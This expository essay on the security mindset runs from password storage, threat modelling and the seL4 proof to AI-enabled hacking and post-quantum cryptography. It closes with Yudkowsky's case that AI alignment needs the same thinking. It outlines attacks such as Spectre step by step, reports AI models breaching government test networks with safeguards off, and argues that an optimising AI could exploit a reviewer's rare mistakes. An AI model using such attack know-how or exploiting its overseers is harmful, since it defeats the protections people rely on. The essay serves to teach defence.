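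The buffer overflow is a common example. A programmer sets aside memory for 100 characters and copies the user's input into it without checking the length. A longer input spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instructions to run. Random text would probably just crash the program, but an attacker can take control by writing an input that puts a chosen address in the right place. Schneider notes that the programmer's false assumption about length was also unnecessary, since the program could have checked it.

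Understanding a system can also greatly reduce the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes a computer centre that gave its users random passwords of eight letters and digits. Trying every such password would have taken 112 years on a computer of the time. But the program that generated them had only 32,768 possible starting values, so it could produce only 32,768 passwords. A friendly user attacked the system by trying them all, which took about a minute.

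Yudkowsky adds that any process that systematically selects for unusual states, hostile or not, will expose failures that chance would not. This is partly why he applies the argument to AI.

An attacker who searches for flaws can also defeat much of the redundancy that protects aircraft. Identical computers in separate compartments can cover for one that overheats, but Schneider points out that an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. In the terms used for aircraft, the beta factor (the share of failures that hit all the copies together) is close to 1, so the extra copies add almost no protection against attack. Extra copies also make secrets less safe. If each computer independently has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking an encryption key, the chance that at least one of three leaks it is nearly 3 in 100.

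Schneider recommends combining defences so that one attack is unlikely to defeat them all. A cash machine asks for a card and a PIN because a thief who steals the card probably won't know the number, but a robber who abducts the customer can get both. Any two defences in one system have something in common, and Schneider admits that designers have only experience and judgement for working out which similarities an attacker could use.

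### Four ways to store a password

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is examining the argument that the system is safe and removing assumptions from it. His main example is password storage.

The simplest way to store passwords is to keep them in a file and restrict who can read it. This assumes that no unauthorised person will see the file. Morris and Thompson, who worked on the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories, recall how that assumption failed at MIT in the early 1960s without any attack. One administrator was editing the password file while another edited the daily message to users. A design error swapped their temporary files, and for a time every terminal printed the password file when somebody logged in. Anyone who got hold of a backup tape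 could also read the file.

An ordinary paranoid might encrypt the password file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer, so that an attacker has to steal both. But the computer still has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so this defense assumes that nobody will get both the file and the key, or trick the computer into using them. That is a slightly weaker form of the original assumption. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because an attacker who can read the disk directly will probably find them all.

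The third method is to store no passwords. When a user chooses a password, the computer puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. It stores the result, called a hash, and discards the password. At the next login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results. This method doesn't assume that the file will stay secret, since typing a stolen hash into the login screen doesn't work. It still assumes that nobody can reverse the function and that the passwords are hard to guess.

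The second of these was badly wrong. An attacker with the password file can hash likely passwords and check each one against every account at once. Morris and Thompson could check a 250,000-word dictionary in about five minutes. They collected 3,289 freely chosen passwords and found that 86 percent were very short, contained only a few lower-case or upper-case letters, or appeared in a dictionary or list of names.

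The fourth method adds a salt, a random number that the computer attaches to each password before hashing it and stores beside the result. The attacker then has to hash each guess again for every different salt in the file. Morris and Thompson used 12-bit salts, which gives 4,096 possible values. A file of 1,000 users would have about 890 different salts, so the five-minute dictionary search would take about three days. With salting, the system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will attack all the accounts together or prepare a dictionary of hashes in advance.

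Salting still relies on each password being hard to guess. Yudkowsky presents the salt as a precaution in case somebody has chosen a weak password, but Morris and Thompson say that it doesn't make any one person's password harder to find. To slow down that search, they replaced the original function with a much slower one.

Designers still use both ideas. The current American standard, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires salts of at least 32 bits and a hashing method that designers can make require more computation as computers get faster. A password used on its own must have at least 15 characters, and the system must reject common or previously exposed passwords. The standard also forbids rules that demand a mixture of character types. Yudkowsky used such rules as an example of shallow thinking, because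 they reject some long, strong passwords and accept weak ones such as "rA1nbow!".

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a sceptical philanthropist called Amber objects that hashing is just a cleverer version of her idea of hiding the key. Coral, the security professional who speaks for Yudkowsky, replies that real categories are often fuzzy but that the two ideas seem to come from different kinds of thinking. Her claim about how other people think is a guess, and there is little evidence for it in the dialogue.

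The objection is partly right, because hashing also rests on assumptions. Schneider says that, other things being equal, a system that depends on weaker assumptions has fewer vulnerabilities. He adds that weaker assumptions usually make a system more expensive and complicated, and that some functions are impossible without stronger ones. A budgeting service that logs in to a customer's bank with the customer's password has to be able to recover that password, so it can't store only a hash.

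The distinction is still useful, whatever its psychology. The safety of the encrypted file depends on all the code that can reach the disk, which may run to millions of lines. The safety of the hash depends much more on one function, which cryptographers anywhere can study. NIST also advises adding a step that uses a secret key, kept apart from the hashes and preferably in protected hardware. This key resembles Amber's hidden key, but losing it does much less harm. Stealing the key to an encrypted file exposes every password in it, whereas an attacker who steals NIST's extra key still has to guess passwords one by one. Yudkowsky accepts such extra layers if the main defence does not depend on them.

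The two approaches also lead people to treat bugs differently. Someone looking for plausible attacks might ignore a crash until somebody shows how to steal data with it, but developers of the OpenBSD operating system treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. Yudkowsky reasons that a crash means the developers were wrong about how their code works, and nobody knows what else it might do. Feynman said much the same about the eroded O-rings. Developers following this policy spend time on bugs that would never have hurt anyone, so it makes more sense for an operating system than for a game.

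### Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder

The advice to assume less is much older than computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, codebooks and machines. The key had to stay secret, but it also had to be short enough to remember and easy to change.

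Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for this rule. If many officers carried a secret system, the enemy might capture it in any skirmish. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help recapture two towns. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the broader lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few of them and make them easy to replace.

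Keeping a design secret can help defenders. Schneider notes that a secret design gives attackers more work, that armies keep some secrets well, and that most published designs attract few reviewers. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Microsoft typically saw a sharp rise in attacks just after it issued a patch, apparently because attackers studied the patch to find the flaw. Secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if designers use it only as an extra layer and make sure that the system would still be safe if the design leaked.

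Open design is also one of eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975. A summary from UC Davis covers all eight, which amount to the following:

- Keep the protection mechanism small and simple.
- Deny access unless somebody has explicitly allowed it.
- Check every access to every object.
- Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of the design.
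- Require more than one key or piece of information where possible.
- Give each program and user only the privileges the job needs.
- Share as little of the mechanism as possible among users.
- Make the protection easy to use.

The second principle, denial by default, favors mistakes that people will notice. Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original argument. Someone wrongly denied access will complain and get the mistake fixed, but if a list of forbidden users omits a name, the system lets that person in and nobody may notice for years. Aviation regulators worry about hidden failures for the same reason.

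Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. Safety and security can conflict in the design of such an exit. A door that locks when the power fails keeps burglars out but could trap people in a fire. A mechanical push bar on the inside lets people out even when the door is locked from the outside.

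Least privilege, the sixth principle, limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found, just as an elevator's wedges stop a fall whatever caused it. In Schneider's example, a spell checker needs to read the document and a dictionary but no other file. Many Unix systems broke this rule by giving their mail delivery program unlimited privileges, so an attacker who took over the program could delete any file on the computer.

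Applying least privilege thoroughly is tedious, because somebody may have to assign millions of separate privileges. Even so, Smith reports that it has become standard practice, while the principles of simplicity and checking every access "have failed to thrive".

### Threat modelling

Teams use a threat model to find weaknesses in their own system that general principles don't reveal. The model is an explicit description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Schneider advises working this out before designing any defences, because a team that starts with the defences may protect the system against the wrong people.

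One popular method is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe its four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The team first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and writes down its security assumptions. It then matches each part of the diagram with the kinds of threat that apply to it, uses checklists to turn these into specific threats, and documents the results.

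Suppose that the gas heater now has a phone app, which sends commands through the manufacturer's server:

| Kind of threat | Example for the heater |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in as the owner |
| Tampering | Someone changes a command on its way to the heater |
| Repudiation | A tenant denies having turned off the heating, and no record exists |
| Information disclosure | The heating schedule reveals when the house is empty |
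| Denial of service | Someone overloads the server during a hard frost |
| Elevation of privilege | A guest gains the right to replace the software that controls the valves |

The last threat is the most dangerous, because new software could open the gas valves with no flame. The manufacturer could check software updates more carefully, which is worth doing. It could also leave the old thermocouple in charge of one valve, so that no command could keep the gas flowing without a flame. Preventing the heater from filling the room with gas would then no longer depend on the server, the app or the update system.

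STRIDE goes through a system part by part, much like failure mode and effects analysis, and it seems to share that method's main weakness. Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students analyse an online newspaper system over three years of a course. The researchers concluded that STRIDE was fairly easy to learn but slow, and that the students overlooked many threats.

Professionals produced more reliable lists in an automotive study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), though only two teams took part. One team used ordinary STRIDE and documented 27 threats. The other used a version that concentrates on the most serious risks and documented 13. The researchers judged none of the threats incorrect, but they couldn't assess 15 of the first team's because the descriptions were too thin. That left the first team with 12 usable threats. It found four high-priority threats, while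 the second team found eight. Two teams are too few to settle which version is better, but the length of the list was clearly a poor measure of success here.

*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions another study that reported very high accuracy at an organisation new to threat modelling. High accuracy doesn't rule out many missed threats, since a short list of obvious ones can be entirely correct. Practitioners have learned little from comparisons between methods. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment because its results had been inconclusive. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the replication found no significant difference in speed or precision either. In other research, practitioners agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure, but they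 were judging their own work. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies have looked at how organisations use threat modelling in practice.

Teams can also hire people to attack the finished system, which is called penetration testing. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared testers who could use an AI language model with testers who could not. Those with the model averaged 15.3 findings and the others 5.6, although the tester with the highest score worked without it. The group with the model found 104 different flaws and the other group found 62, with 46 in common. Together they found 120, and the fish-counting arithmetic used for the hospital teams suggests that there were probably at least 104 × 62 ÷ 46, or about 140. The testers without the model found 11 flaws rated high or critical that the other group missed,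 so a company that can afford both kinds of test should probably use both.

### The seL4 proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the 10<sup>100</sup> bad ones in Yudkowsky's example, which no amount of testing can do. The best-known case is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and what every other program may do, so a flaw in it can undo all the protections built on top of it.

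Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the main proof in 2009. They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification does not allow. A computer checked every step. The proof rules out buffer overflows and many other common flaws in that code. Testing and use had already exposed 16 defects, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144. Later proofs showed that the kernel, if set up correctly, stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

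The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software, and a program with millions of lines would need far more. This is a strong practical reason to keep the most critical part of a system small, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised.

Klein's team also listed what they had assumed to be correct without proof: the compiler, which translates C into the processor's instructions; some 600 lines of hand-written low-level code; the code that starts the kernel; and the hardware. In 2013 researchers removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the translated program matched the C code. The specification could still be flawed, since a kernel can follow it and not do what its users need.

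The kernel has also held up against professional attackers. In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave the attackers full control of one program running on it. They could crash that program but could not reach the flight controls. This was only one test, but it began with the kind of break-in that least privilege is meant to contain.

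The hardware assumption was harder to defend, because attackers can work below the level that a proof describes. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, compares them to a burglar who got around a hotel office's well-guarded door by cutting through the closet wall of the room next door. In January 2018 researchers announced two such attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown.

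Spectre exploits a feature that makes processors faster. When a processor has to wait for the result of a check, it guesses the result and carries on, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. One version of the attack goes like this:

1. A program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading the item there.
2. The attacker requests many valid positions, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
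3. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the result. But the data it loaded stays in the cache, a small store of recently used memory.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

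The program never violates its own check, so someone reading the code would find nothing wrong. The leak comes from timing, which most descriptions of a program's behavior omit. Morris and Thompson had encountered a much simpler timing leak in the 1970s. Their login program hashed the password only if the user name existed, so a failed login took about half a second longer when the name was valid, and an attacker could use the delay to discover who had an account. They fixed it by hashing the password either way.

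The seL4 proofs remained true after Spectre because the proof about reading data without permission had explicitly excluded leaks through timing. A system could therefore satisfy it and still leak secrets. Meltdown more directly contradicted an assumption, that processors stop ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory. The affected chips, mostly made by Intel, did not do so reliably, and the seL4 developers had to change how the kernel arranged its memory on them.

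Because the seL4 team had written its assumptions down, anyone could see which guarantees were in doubt. Removing the timing assumption has been harder. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues modified seL4 to clear the cache and other shared parts of the processor when it switches between programs that should not share information. They found that some processors offered no way to clear everything, so software alone could not close every leak on them.

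## How far software makers have adopted the mindset

In Randall Munroe's xkcd comic *Voting Software*, from August 2018, a reporter asks three groups of engineers about their work. An aircraft designer calls modern airliners incredibly resilient, and a building engineer says that elevators are "nearly incapable of falling". The software engineers are terrified by the idea of computerised voting, and one explains that "our entire field is bad at what we do".

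Robert Graham, a security researcher, replied the same day in Errata Security's *That XKCD on voting machine software is wrong* (2018). He argued that the comic confuses accidents with attacks. He wrote that electronic voting machines make fewer accidental errors than the punch-card machines they replaced, so they are fine if judged on accidents, as elevators are. He added that airplanes would be hopeless if judged on their own resistance to attack, as voting machines are, because they rely on airport screening and limits on the sale of anti-aircraft missiles.

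Graham is right that an elevator would not survive a saboteur with a blowtorch. But one of his readers replied that a device has to withstand the threats it actually faces, and elections have far more enemies than elevators do.

His claim about accidents is weaker. In 2004 a voting machine in Carteret County, North Carolina, lost 4,438 votes because it kept accepting ballots after its memory was full. No paper copy existed, so nobody could recover the votes. In 2019 machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, recorded 164 votes for a candidate for judge out of about 55,000 ballots. Those machines also printed a paper record, and officials counted it and found that the candidate had won.

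The Pennsylvania case supports the best part of Graham's reply. He compared a paper trail to Otis's elevator brake because it works no matter how badly the software fails. American election officials have largely adopted paper trails. About 98 percent of votes in 2024 had a paper record, up from roughly 80 percent in 2016.

The comic overstated how safe airplanes are. Less than three months after it appeared, the MCAS software contributed to the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. Still, airliners run on software too, as readers of Explain xkcd's *2030* pointed out, and it rarely kills anyone, so programmers can evidently do careful work when somebody demands it and pays for it. The computer scientist Geoff Kuenning adds that aircraft and elevator makers had decades to learn, while makers of voting machines resisted experts' advice (Kuenning, 2018). Jonathan Shapiro, formerly of Johns Hopkins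 University, was angrier and asked why nobody had gone to jail over a voting machine with the built-in password "abcde".

### Microsoft's two promises

In 2001, a worm called Code Red used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect about 359,000 computers in 14 hours. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and reviewed old code.

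In 2004 Microsoft adopted a permanent, compulsory process called the Security Development Lifecycle. Teams have to draw up a threat model during design, avoid programming functions that often cause overflows, and test the program with malformed input before release. Security staff review the results and can hold back the release.

By Microsoft's count, researchers disclosed 66 flaws in Windows Vista in its first year, 45 percent fewer than the 119 in Windows XP, which predated the process. Such counts also depend on how hard people look, and researchers may have looked less hard at Vista because it was unpopular, but Vista probably did have fewer flaws.

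In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw meant it also worked for the email accounts of companies and governments. The hackers read mail from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel loosely modelled on the NTSB, concluded in 2024 that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage. It neither automated the job nor set an alarm for keys that were too old. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed activity logs for which it paid extra.

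Dropping a precaution because it had caused trouble was an understandable mistake, but somebody should have asked what the precaution was for. A month after the board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, as Gates had 22 years earlier.

Unlike aviation's investigators, the software board had no permanent agency behind it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

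### Memory-safe languages

The most successful change has been to stop relying on programmers to avoid buffer overflows. C and C++ leave programmers to prevent them, but in a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many memory errors and the running program checks for others. In 2019 Microsoft estimated that memory errors caused about 70 percent of the flaws it fixed each year.

Google began writing new parts of its Android phone software in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Its figures show how the share of Android's flaws that came from memory errors changed:

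| Year | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76 percent |
| 2022 | 35 percent |
| 2024 | 24 percent |
| 2025 | Below 20 percent |

This worked without a rewrite because flaws are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the ones in old code. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If programmers stop adding memory errors, the total falls as people fix the old ones.

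In November 2025 Google reported finding one memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. One flaw is very little data, but even the 95 percent upper bound for Rust is about 1 per million lines, a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. Researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, but that probably can't explain so large a gap. The flaw was an overflow that Google caught before release, and a second layer of protection in Android would have turned it into a crash.

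The new code was also easier to work with. Programmers had to undo changes to it about a quarter as often, and reviews took 25 percent less time.

These results count against a popular argument that software can't learn much from safety engineering. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* makes this argument by contrasting seat belts, which guard against a danger that never changes, with software defences, which face attackers who adapt. It adds that a standard defence can itself become the weak point when thousands of companies buy the same faulty firewall. Both points are true, but an attacker can't adapt to a check that makes an overflow impossible, and an Android user has no more decisions to make about it than someone wearing a seat belt.

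*Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the worst flaw fixed that month let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. The number of flaws patched each month is a poor measure of whether Android is getting worse, since it also rises when people get better at finding them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an error in Falcon, a program that watches for intruders, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Falcon, which is sold by the security company CrowdStrike, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where an error can stop the whole computer.

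CrowdStrike often sent Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. One type of file had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Testers missed the mismatch because every earlier file of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The file CrowdStrike sent on July 19 required a particular value there, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The program that checked files before release passed this one because it was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values.

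CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

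CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent the files that tell Falcon about new attacks to everyone at once because they were urgent. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the computers and waited a few minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It now releases these files in stages too and lets customers delay them.

A memory-safe language would have caught the bad read, but that alone would not have been enough, because a program that halts on an error inside the kernel still crashes the computer. Falcon also needed a safe way to handle the error, such as discarding a file it could not read and continuing with the previous one.

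### Why makers can sell unsafe software

Software licences usually limit what a customer can recover after a failure. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers say their contract caps CrowdStrike's liability at a few million. In 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to go ahead. CrowdStrike kept about 97 percent of its subscription revenue in the quarter after the outage.

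Buyers also can't tell how secure a program is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how a market is ruined when buyers can't judge quality, and Ross Anderson applied the idea to software in 2001. Suppose careful security work adds $20 to the cost of a program. If customers can't tell the careful program from the careless one, they won't pay the extra $20, and the careful company loses money or stops being careful. Elevator riders can't judge the brakes either, but an inspector does it for them.

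Software makers can repair their products cheaply after release. When Schneier (2018) posted the voting comic on his blog, one reader contrasted engineers, who aim to deliver something that won't need rebuilding, with software companies that schedule their repairs in advance, as Microsoft does on "Patch Tuesday". A carmaker that recalls a million cars has to pay for a million repairs, whereas a software company writes a patch once and its customers test and install it at their own expense. Companies that release early also win customers who later find it hard to leave.

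This is a sensible way to make a game, and Wildavsky would probably have approved of it. It becomes a problem because hospitals buy software from the same industry on much the same terms.

### Pledges and laws

The US government tried to persuade software makers through a "secure by design" campaign, which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, began in 2023. A year later CISA asked companies to sign a pledge with seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords and whole classes of flaw. More than 250 signed, but the pledge was voluntary and companies faced no penalty for breaking it. The two officials who led the campaign resigned in April 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped a rule that made agencies collect signed statements from suppliers about how they develop software, so each agency now decides what to ask.

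The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for most hardware and software sold there that can connect to another device or a network, including products from foreign companies. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules.

| In force from | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or of a severe security incident, and give details within 72 hours |
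| December 11, 2027 | Assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure, list the software components and supply security updates, usually for at least five years |

The heaviest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. For most products, though, the manufacturer will judge its own compliance, as Boeing did for much of the 737 MAX. The reporting duty has been in force for less than three months, so it is too early to say whether the law makes products safer.

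A separate EU directive on liability lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property or destroyed data caused by defective software, without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and a missing security update can count as a defect. The directive covers only individuals, so it would not help an airline in Delta's position.

### What AI changed in 2026

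Releasing software first and repairing it later depends on attackers being few, expensive or slow. In 2026, AI made all three conditions less true. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. That network had stronger defences, and its designers had not planted a way in.

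Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to attack. But $50 is low enough that a company relying on being too expensive to attack should reconsider. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has told organisations to reassess their resilience.

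AI also helps the people who repair software. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 a task, and models have improved a great deal since. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed a letter that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, credits AI with already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

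The same letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell both the models and the defences, so they stand to gain from raising the alarm, but the institute's tests independently support the warning.

Whether makers or attackers gain more probably depends on when the search happens. Before release, the maker has the source code and can repair a flaw without anyone else learning of it. After release, attackers can use models to work out more quickly which flaw a patch fixes, and customers may take months to install the patch. Customers often installed patches too late even when attackers did this work by hand. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world in minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Now that searching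 takes less work, makers have more reason to look for flaws before the product goes on sale, and less excuse for not doing so.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

Governments and software companies are now replacing much of the world's encryption before any known attacker can break it. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key using public-key cryptography. One common method, RSA, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could recover them quickly. A similar method would break the other public-key systems in common use, but no quantum computer is yet big enough to carry out either attack.

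Waiting for one would be a mistake, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, warns that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a sum. Suppose that medical records must stay secret for 20 years, that a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, and that a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away:

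- Last records sent with the old encryption: year 8
- Those records must stay secret until: 8 + 20 = year 28
- Exposed for: 28 − 15 = 13 years

The hospital in this example should have started 13 years ago.

In 2016 NIST opened a public competition to replace encryption methods that quantum computers could break, and cryptographers spent years attacking the entries. In 2022 two researchers broke one promising candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three standards in 2024. It has since chosen another method as a backup for one of them, ML-KEM, because the two rely on different mathematics. Many browsers and websites use an old method and a new one together, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

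A threat unrelated to quantum computers emerged in July 2026, when researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could test them more thoroughly before adopting them.

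On December 5, after telling the government, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's new standards are unaffected. Both had expected to replace the cryptography in their own systems in several years, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027 and to finish critical systems earlier.

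Three days before the announcement, the NSA and two other US agencies had also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while urging a faster switch. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too wanted businesses to move quickly.

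Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods or named the algorithms. This gives defenders time, but it also means a hospital or water company can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Replacement algorithms already exist, so organisations can start switching without waiting to find out. NIST began work on them in case somebody built a quantum computer, and they turned out to be useful against a danger that few people had in mind in 2016.

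The new standards could still fail. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that separate research by Anthropic has weakened the mathematics behind two of the three new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic knows of no practical attack but is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. This is a good reason to use old and new methods together, and to build systems whose owners can change algorithms again without replacing everything.

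An executive order in June 2026 moved the federal deadline for switching to quantum-resistant algorithms from 2035 to 2030, and Google is aiming for 2029. Equipment with cryptography built into its chips will be the hardest to switch. Its owner may never be able to update it, so it has to be quantum-resistant when it is bought. From January 1, 2027, new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

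## The argument over whether AI needs the security mindset

Cryptographers could start replacing today's encryption early because they had worked out what might break it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2017 that the makers of advanced AI need to think the same way, because they may not get a second attempt. Other researchers answer that training an AI has little in common with designing a cipher, and that habits from computer security will mislead the people who train it. Most of the dispute is about alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

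### Yudkowsky's case

People will attack AI systems, which is the obvious reason to secure them, but Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's dialogue that they would need securing even if nobody did. His reason was that a search can expose rare failures without being hostile, and a capable AI searches whenever it looks for the best way to reach a goal.

Suppose that an AI proposes plans and a reviewer scores them. One plan in a million is harmful but looks so good that the reviewer gives it top marks. The chance that the AI submits such a plan depends on how many it compares:

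- One plan picked at random: 1 in 1 million
- The best-scoring of 10,000 plans: about 1 in 100
- The best-scoring of 1 million plans: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent

As the AI in this example compares more plans, the reviewer's rare mistake becomes the likely outcome, even though the AI has no wish to deceive anyone. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a site that explained ideas about AI safety, draws the same parallel with computer security and argues that a system smarter than its designers may optimise in ways they did not foresee.

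Yudkowsky concludes that a design should be safe whatever the answers to certain hard questions. He once proposed measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress unlikely, but Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. He said the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which works whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond.

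He would treat new abilities the same way. The AI would wait for an operator to approve each one, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's denial by default, so safety would not depend on an operator noticing trouble and pressing a button in time.

The proposal still assumes that somebody will measure improvement correctly and recognise a new ability when it appears, but an AI may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Yudkowsky accepts that the mechanism could fail because of some other mistake. He would rather have that problem than a system that hurts people even when it works as designed.

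His more demanding rule is that an AI should never run a search that would harm people if the search succeeded. He considers blocking the harmful results one at a time a shallow defence, like hiding seven keys in seven places. The rule is good advice for a programmer who writes the search, but it is much harder to follow with a modern neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can simply delete the part that searches.

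His advice to rest a system's safety on few assumptions applies here too, and *Security Mindset*, LessWrong's guide to the subject, adds that each should be very certain. An argument that needs five independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, has only a 77 percent chance of holding.

### The odds against a careless project

Yudkowsky's second dialogue of 2017, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about a fictional company that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When an investor worries that somebody might trick the drones into giving money away, Topaz answers that of course nobody will program them to do that.

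Coral, the security expert, thinks the project is hopeless and that an outside adviser could not save it. She believes a project this new needs a founder or fully trusted cofounder with the security mindset, because an adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution. She puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1, and says that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1.

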